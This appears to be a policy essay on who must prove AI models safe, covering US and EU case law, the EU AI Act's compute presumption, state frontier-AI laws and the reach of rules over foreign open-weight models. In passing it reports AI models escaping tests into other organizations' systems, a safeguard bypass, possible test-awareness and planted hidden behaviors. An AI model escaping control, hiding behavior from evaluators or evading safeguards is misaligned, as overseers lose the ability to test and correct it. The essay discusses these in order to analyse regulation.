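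Companies sometimes defeat a rule because the agency failed to address their objections. The Seventh Circuit's *Capital Cities Abc, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1994) recounts how television networks had earlier won this way against Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules limiting their financial interest in programs. The FCC then dropped most of the restrictions. The Sixth Circuit's *Cincinnati Bell Tel. Co. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1995) adds that an agency restricting who may hold a license must explain why milder measures would not be enough.

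A company can't defeat a rule just by pointing to gaps in the data. The law firm Severson & Werson summarizes a case in which the FCC asked for evidence about the effects of relaxing a limit on television station ownership, received none, and made a prediction from the little data it had. The court upheld the FCC's decision. A dissenting AI developer would therefore do better to submit test results than to object that nobody else has any.

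### If an agency cited Anthropic and Meta objected

Suppose Congress told an agency to require proof of safety for models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and the agency proposed to cover all frontier developers, citing Amodei's essays as evidence. Meta would file comments against the proposal, and the agency would have to answer the important ones when it published the final rule. The table lists objections Meta could plausibly raise.

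| Meta's objection | An answer that would probably fail | What the agency would need to write |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei runs a competitor that could benefit from the rule. | He is an expert. | Which of his statements are reports of events and which are forecasts, and what other evidence confirms the reports. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, agree on the main facts of the July break-in. |
| Our models are different. | All frontier models are alike. | What tests of Meta's own models found, including Meta's report that it could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse from Muse Wonder without safeguards. |
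| No incident has come close to a catastrophe. | The stakes are too high to wait. | The steps by which a loss of control could lead to mass death, the assumptions at each step, and which scientists accept or reject them. |
| Delay would concentrate power and help foreign rivals. | That is not a safety question. | How long reviews would take, and why the reduction in risk would be worth that much delay. |
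| Outside audits would be enough. | No answer. | Why an audit that cannot stop a release would fail to prevent harm that nobody can reverse. |

The agency could answer the second objection almost entirely from Meta's own documents. Meta would also find it awkward to call the step from loss of control to catastrophe speculative, since its safety framework assumes that step. Amodei's essays would help most with the first and third objections, but only together with other evidence.

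The third objection is the hardest to answer. An agency could support a rule about cyberattacks with strong evidence, but a rule about irreversible loss of control would depend on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Courts usually defer more to agencies' predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court did for nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). But the regulators in that case had explained their uncertainties and their reasons for acting anyway. An agency that relied on the seniority of the people issuing warnings would not have explained either.

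### Disagreement among scientists in European and trade law

European courts accept precaution more openly than American ones. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on laws, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The governments feared that bacteria in animals would develop resistance and pass it to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed Danish evidence about virginiamycin and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

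Pfizer challenged an EU ban and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (case T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. The judges held that public authorities do not have to wait until a risk is fully apparent before acting. The Council could even depart from its own committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. But it could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and it needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. The ban applied even though Pfizer disagreed and had conceded nothing.

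World trade law has a similar rule about minority opinions. The European Community banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's food safety agreement requires governments to base such bans on a risk assessment. In *EC-Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a divergent opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". It also held that the complaining countries had to make an initial case before the Europeans had to defend the ban.

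The Europeans still lost because their evidence did not adequately support the measure. Their studies suggested that hormones can cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues left in meat when farmers use hormones to promote growth. One expert, George Lucier, did estimate a small cancer risk from eating such meat, but he had not studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body did not think his opinion outweighed the contrary studies. For one of the six hormones, the Europeans had almost no assessment, and they could not make up for the missing evidence by appealing to precaution.

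The agreement covers food and the health of animals and plants, so it would not apply to a law on AI models, but the reasoning is a good guide to how far a concession can go. Amodei is a qualified source, and a government could reasonably act on his view even if most developers rejected it. But an essay about what AI swarms might do is general evidence, like a study of hormones as a group. Under a similar rule, a regulator who wanted to restrict Meta's models would want evidence about models like them.

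### Food additives since 1958

American food law is an example of a general burden of proof. Until 1958 the government had to prove that a chemical in food was harmful before it could remove the food from sale. The Food Additives Amendment of that year reversed the burden. A new additive is now illegal until the FDA issues a regulation setting out how companies may safely use it. The company that wants the regulation supplies the studies, and the FDA must refuse if they fail to establish safety. The agency defines safety as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful under the intended conditions of use.

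As with drugs, the manufacturer's confidence in its product does not matter, and neither does a competitor's belief that it is dangerous. The main exception to the approval requirement is for substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, such as vinegar. If experts are genuinely divided over a substance, it does not qualify, and the company has to seek approval.

An AI law with the same structure would give concessions a more definite role. When the chief scientists of several laboratories say that their systems might escape human control, nobody can claim that experts generally recognize such systems as safe. A good argument for his side would not be enough to exempt Zuckerberg, because disagreement among experts would itself trigger the requirement.

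The exception has also become the law's weak point. For decades the FDA has let companies decide for themselves that a substance is generally recognized as safe, without telling the agency, so some ingredients have reached the market with no government review. An AI rule with a similar exception would let the companies that most wanted to avoid the rule decide whether it applied to them. Food regulators could also estimate a safe dose by feeding an additive to animals and allowing a wide margin, while AI regulators have no equivalent method.

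### Federal measures in 2026

By early December 2026, the federal government had put no such burden on AI developers in general. President Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States in the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. That authority lets him direct federal agencies, but a president generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government early access to their models and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

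Under the order, three agencies were to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and use them to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's central category, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "egregious" and thought the order was preparing the ground for a licensing system. OpenAI said it would comply. In the same week it proposed making evaluations of the most capable models mandatory, but without letting the government's evaluators "approve or block deployments". OpenAI, a conceding developer, was therefore offering to produce evidence but not to accept the burden of persuasion.

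Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Commerce relied on export control law, which fits the situation badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. The law also controls the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Claude receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing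 as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign companies use such answers to train copies, a worry Anthropic has often raised.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which uncovered minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

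Commerce bound Anthropic through a finding about that company alone, not a general rule, and did so without a hearing or a published standard. That is much closer to the street in Denver than to the citywide tax increase. The export control statute exempts most such actions from ordinary rulemaking procedures and from the kind of review the Supreme Court carried out in *State Farm*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce had regularly sent letters of this type about chip sales to particular customers in China, but never one this broad. The Cato Institute objected that companies must be able to know the rules in advance and adjust their behavior.

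Four members of Congress from both parties raised the same concern with Commerce in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, and whether it would hold a public rulemaking before extending the control to others. A measure that applies to one developer while its rivals sell similar models does little for safety. This control also happened to fall on a company that openly admits the danger.

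Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, but reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and government testers had agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", Spencer Fane reports. Anthropic had in effect carried a burden of proof without being told beforehand what it needed to prove. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

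The administration returned to voluntary measures in September with an accord signed by Meta, Nvidia and four other companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the vice president as saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. On December 3 the six signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, noted that the accord is still nonbinding. It therefore covers companies that concede nothing only because they chose to sign.

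### Bills in Congress

A statute could go much further, but Congress had not passed one by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors and blocked state laws on model development for three years. Transformer reported that the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it followed its own policy. By July there was also a FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) called a possible first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the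 federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Three stronger proposals were pending in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The three proposals place the burden of proof differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to affirmative safety, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test them even before internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Trahan's revised FRONTIER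 Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the government would apparently have to make the case for blocking a model.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of these bills depends on what a developer believes about catastrophe. The same is true of the EU's AI Act and the state laws that use size or revenue thresholds. If Congress passed one of the bills, Meta and Nvidia would have to comply for any models it covered, and Anthropic's warnings would not be part of the legal basis. But the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Even if a later Congress passed the SAFE AI Act unchanged, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

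| Measure in 2026 | Legal basis | Evidence | Effect on a company that objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | President's general authority | Classified tests of cyber ability | It can decline to take part |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Export control law | One disputed way around the safeguards | Bound Anthropic alone, until June 30 |
| White House accord, September 29 | The companies' agreement | None required | It can refuse to sign |
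| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | Congress's power over commerce, if enacted | Whatever persuades Congress | They would bind every covered developer |

### What concessions add to the case for a rule

If Amodei, Altman and Hassabis withdrew their warnings, a statute requiring proof of safety would remain valid, because Congress did not need the warnings to enact it. An agency's rule would probably survive too if the agency had relied mainly on tests and incidents. If the rule did not survive, the agency had too little evidence when it adopted the rule.

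The warnings are still useful in a rulemaking record. They help show that reputable experts share an agency's assumptions about future systems, which mattered in the Benzene case and at the WTO. Developers also know what precautions cost. If Anthropic tells a regulator that it can run a certain test in two weeks, Meta will find it harder to argue that the test is impossible. That statement may help the regulator more than another estimate of the probability of extinction, and a company can make it without conceding any catastrophic risk.

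The warnings probably matter most before a rule exists, when they help persuade legislators to act. Anyone deciding how to vote should consider whether they are giving Amodei too much credit, since a general burden of proof would delay useful products from every developer, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. Courts will not consider that question when they apply the rule.

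## Rules triggered by a model's size or abilities, with a right to rebut

Lawmakers in Brussels and several American states have used measurable criteria to decide which companies their AI laws cover, such as the computing power used in training, a model's abilities and a company's revenue. Companies' opinions of the danger would be a poor criterion because they are easy to change. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a burden of proof, since it presumes that the largest models are among the most capable and leaves it to the developer to show otherwise.

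### The presumption above 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the abilities of the most advanced models. It includes catastrophic risk but is much broader.

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter this category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission, the EU's executive body, may decide that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications).

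The law therefore presumes that a model is very capable, not that it will cause a catastrophe. That presumption is much easier to defend, because developers spend so much on computing power to make their models more capable.

The Commission can designate a smaller model, so training efficiently may not exempt a developer from the rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the criteria include the model's size, data, test results and autonomy. Market reach is another criterion, and the Act presumes it once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

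### What a developer has to show to get out

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can know this before training starts, because they reserve computing power in advance. The notification may include arguments that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the developer "was not able to demonstrate" this, the Commission must reject the arguments. The developer therefore has to produce the evidence and persuade the Commission, and inconclusive evidence counts against it.

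The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe what might persuade it to accept a rebuttal. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer should submit test results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

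Safeguards do not count at this stage. A developer that has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests still has a model with systemic risk, though it can later cite the refusals as evidence that it is reducing that risk.

Before the Commission makes a final decision to reject a rebuttal, the developer can see a draft, inspect the file and respond, but its duties apply in the meantime. If the rebuttal succeeds, those duties end when the Commission informs the developer, which must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

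This procedure suits a company whose model is weaker than its size suggests. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier when the Act passed might not qualify today. The procedure offers little to a company that builds one of the world's best models and thinks the fears are exaggerated. Jensen Huang's objection that forecasts of collapse are unscientific, for example, is not about the specific characteristics of any model.

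### Duties, with or without the code of practice

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers in this category to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks.

These duties fall short of affirmative safety. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. The developer must show that it is doing the required work, which is different from showing that the result is safe.

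Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, so it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. According to the guidelines, it has to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the code. Companies that don't sign may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that signs only part of the code, as xAI did, loses the benefit of signing for the parts it leaves out.

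Refusing the code therefore changed how Meta proves its compliance but not what it has to do. The code is still the likely standard for judging Meta's compliance. The extra work may be modest, since Meta's own safety framework covers much of what the code does.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that open-source models with systemic risk must also meet these additional obligations, although other open-source models may be exempt from some of the Act's basic requirements.

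### Amendments and the first enforcement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. Its main delays are to the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category for sensitive uses such as hiring. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

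The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, have a model withdrawn and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

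OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became the first test. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had broken out of tests and entered other organizations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

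As of December 5, the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings but had not yet done so. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the cases could begin that month or be delayed until January.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that the Act may not cover models that escape during testing, so the outcome is uncertain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or prototyping that are not yet on the market. However, the guidelines treat everything after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life, and count cyberattacks and a model copying itself out among serious incidents. If the definition prevails over the guidelines, the Act would miss some of the most worrying systems until their developers put them on the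 market.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Companies with the full duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
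| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits as a first for any state. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own rules, which the company's own report probably wouldn't reveal. But none of the three laws makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. They require disclosure, reporting or audits, and leave the government to justify stopping a model.

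California's law has no counterpart to Article 52, so a developer above the threshold cannot argue for an exemption, but the law also requires less of it. A company can consider catastrophic risk negligible, and its chief executive can say so publicly, but it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses that risk. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

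An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, explains that it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as smaller ones that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. A developer could have obtained an exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had hazardous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise it would have needed a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Developers could thus have rebutted the presumption that a model was dangerous, whereas European developers mostly have to rebut the presumption that it is highly capable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

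### A worked example

Developers can estimate training computation with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token.

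Suppose one model has 104 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens, while a smaller model has 30 billion and trains on 15 trillion.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

The larger model crosses the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens but would need about 160 trillion to cross California's. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, and an error that large would not change any result in the table.

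Whether a model crosses the European line can depend on which parameters the developer counts. The guidelines' formula uses total parameters, but they offer it only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had about 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far above the line. Counting only the active ones gives 3.0 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the line. The second figure is much closer to the computation actually performed, so Kimi K2, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, probably fell outside the presumption.

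The formula covers only the main training run. Under the guidelines, a developer must also add later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, including data it discards. It can leave out failed experiments and, more importantly, the computing used to train a stronger model whose outputs the new model learns from. Distillation could therefore produce a very capable model that stays below the threshold.

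Computing power is thus a good first filter, because a developer knows the number before training starts and can calculate it in an afternoon. But it is a poor final test, because it becomes a less reliable guide to ability each time someone finds a more efficient method. The Commission is supposed to update the threshold when necessary and can designate models that the threshold misses, but a law with only a fixed compute threshold provides for neither.

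### Whether a confident developer can rebut cheaply

Supporters of such rules can argue that a dissenter whose models really are harmless should be able to prove it with little effort. This is largely true of weak models. A developer whose model scores well below the leading ones on standard tests can send the Commission results it probably collected for its own use. The developer of the smaller model in the example does not have to send any results unless the Commission designates it.

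It is hard to prove by testing that a highly capable model is harmless. One success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but any number of failures doesn't rule out a success on the next attempt. Kimi K3 completed the British government's simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, an evaluator who made ten attempts would miss the ability about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

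Statisticians can put a price on greater certainty. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below *p* when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 attempts in a row that all fail. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that each attempt by GLM-5.2 on that network costs $46, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $138,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts and cost nearly $14 million.

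One of the guidelines' examples assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate. On those figures, the larger model in the worked example takes about 10.5 million chip-hours to train, or $21 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The first set of tests would add less than 1 percent to that training cost, and the second would add about two-thirds.

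Even the expensive version would cover only one network and one way of prompting it. Someone else might find a better prompt or give the model better tools, and anyone who can download the weights can retrain it. The model might also behave differently if it detects it is being tested. More attempts of the same kind do not help with any of these problems.

The lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is also only weak evidence about the safety of a new model that can do things its predecessors could not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes slightly too far when it argues that this record "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", because uneventful years are some evidence.

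Even Meta, a rich company with a confident chief executive, could not rule out that Muse Wonder would pose a high risk without safeguards. How hard a rebuttal is depends mostly on the model's abilities and little on the developer's confidence.

Regulators would usually ask for less than near-certainty. A developer might show that its model failed a set of hard tests by a wide margin, that outside experts had tried to get the best performance from it, and that the harm in question requires abilities the model lacks. Such evidence would be enough for many models, at a cost between the two figures above.

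Weil proposes testing a company's confidence another way, by making developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause, even if they had been careful, and requiring them to insure the most hazardous systems. A company that was right that its model was safe would pay only the premium, which would be low if insurers agreed. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and no policy could cover the worst ones, as Weil acknowledges.

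### Do companies that warn gain from the rules?

Critics who suspect ulterior motives behind the warnings can point to a plausible one: a rule can hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Anthropic already employs people to test models and write safety frameworks, so a law requiring this work would add little to its costs, while a newcomer would have to start from nothing. Rules also tend to copy what the leading companies already do. A company that sells access to closed models can add safeguards after release, but a company that publishes weights cannot.

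The problem is worse for small developers because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose that tests, reports and staff cost any developer $10 million a year, a made-up figure. That is 20 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, 2 percent for one with $500 million, and less than 0.01 percent for Meta, which had more than $160 billion in 2024. The European fines can also be proportionally larger for small companies. The €15 million maximum exceeds 3 percent of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and it is 30 percent for a company with €50 million.

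The objection is therefore much stronger for startups than for Meta, which can afford compliance more easily than Anthropic can. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI rules and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. (The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the figure comes from the *Times*.) A company with that budget is unlikely to worry about the cost of tests and reports. It probably fears delay and stricter future laws. Both are reasonable to argue about, but they have little to do with startups.

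Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Both a sincere company and one seeking an advantage would make such a donation, so it is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives.

OpenAI's record is a poor fit for the theory that AI companies warn of catastrophe to get laws that burden their competitors. OpenAI gives such warnings, but it opposed California's SB-1047 in 2024, even though the bill would have applied to all its competitors. Its president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that fights strict state regulation. The first European cases look likely to fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code of practice, so companies that asked for rules to hurt their rivals would have miscalculated.

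Even a self-serving motive would not make a rule bad, as DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows. Without common rules, careful companies are at a disadvantage. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The company that holds its model back may then lose customers to the one that doesn't.

Lawmakers can reduce the harm to smaller competitors by reserving the heaviest duties for companies above a certain size. California sets that floor by revenue, although smaller developers above the compute line still have to publish basic information about their models and report incidents. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A floor based on spending on computing power would cover such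 a company while sparing a startup that builds on other people's models.

A capability trigger would exempt weak models no matter who makes them, as Amodei proposed for startups and universities. It would also cover capable models trained efficiently enough to fall below a compute threshold. But a developer would have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applies to it. The EU's rules avoid much of this expense, because a developer below the compute threshold can usually assume that its model is exempt until the Commission tells it otherwise.

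Public evaluators could cover some of the cost of testing and keep large companies from designing the tests to suit themselves. The American and British institutes already test models from companies that did not ask them to, and a startup could use their results in a rebuttal. But every developer would want its results before its planned release date, and a unit of 36 people would have trouble keeping up. Developers at the back of the queue would lose time that Zuckerberg says American companies cannot spare. A government that wants to test everyone's models fairly therefore has to pay for enough evaluators to do it quickly.

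## Developers and downloaded models beyond a rule's reach

More evaluators would not help with a model that its developer has already released for download. To enforce a burden of proof, a regulator needs legal authority over the developer and a practical way to keep the model out of use until the developer meets it. The regulator usually has both with a closed American model, because the company can switch the model off. With a Chinese open-weight model, the regulator may have formal authority over the developer but be unable to withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

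### When a law reaches a foreign company

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies with no office there. A developer can do that by selling access online or by offering the weights for download. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it if its model has systemic risk, even if the model is open-source. Moonshot could therefore have to run the same tests and file the same incident reports with the Commission as OpenAI. But a company with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine.

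A developer may try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the provider's duties. A company that retrains someone else's model can also become a provider, generally if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training's computing power.

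American state laws can reach foreign companies too. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. But the $500 million revenue floor may exempt smaller Chinese developers such as Zhipu, whose 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan ($43 million). Alibaba's revenue is far above the floor.

The U.S. Constitution also limits a state's courts, which generally have authority over a company only if it has some deliberate connection to the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker had injured his hand in a British manufacturer's metal-cutting machine. The company sold its machines through an independent American distributor, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no authority over the manufacturer.

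A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers has a much closer connection than that. One that uploads weights and takes no money from anyone in the state looks more like the British manufacturer. The difference may be narrowing, since Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that run their models (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A developer that collects money from American hosts will find it harder to deny seeking American business.

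### A Chinese model on an American cloud

Suppose Moonshot publishes the weights of a new model, and an American cloud company downloads them and runs the model for its customers. The table shows whom lawmakers could require, at each stage, to prove that the model is safe.

| Stage | Who could owe proof | What a regulator could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot trains the model in China | Moonshot, under Chinese law | Further training, internal use and release |
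| Moonshot publishes the weights | Moonshot, under Chinese law or the law of a market it enters | Uncontrolled copying, but only if the proof comes first |
| The cloud company offers the model | The cloud company | Use through that company |
| Customers download and retrain their own copies | Each customer | Little, apart from punishing misuse |

The cloud company currently has almost no duties under European or state AI rules. The European guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model, rather than the website that stores it, as the model's provider, and the state laws put their main duties on the companies that develop frontier models.

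A new law could require the cloud company hosting a model to prove that the model is safe. The company could do part of this well, since it can test the model, add filters, watch for misuse and cut off customers. But it did not train the model, so it knows little about the training data, earlier failures or whether anyone planted a hidden behavior in the weights. If Congress demanded evidence about these, the company could supply it only with the developer's help, and without that help the law would in effect ban the company from hosting the model.

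The host's proof would also come too late to stop others from using the weights. Even proof before publication would come too late if the danger is that a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July.

Hosts are still a useful place to apply a rule, because few people own enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips would cost $36 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, so a rule for hosts would have to cover companies that rent out bare machines as well as those that offer the model as a finished service. The rule would not bind data centers abroad.

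### The American debate of July 2026

The Trump administration had already considered making hosts responsible for Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes a proposed executive order that would have required American companies hosting the models to guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them. The Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had circulated draft rules that would use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. Security officials considered warning businesses about the models. All these efforts stalled because other officials feared they would harm innovation.

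Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived calls to restrict Chinese models in July. White House officials said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions. Several officials who had opposed restrictions had left by then. Those who remained reportedly preferred to discourage the use of Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing, threats of blacklisting and publicity about security flaws.

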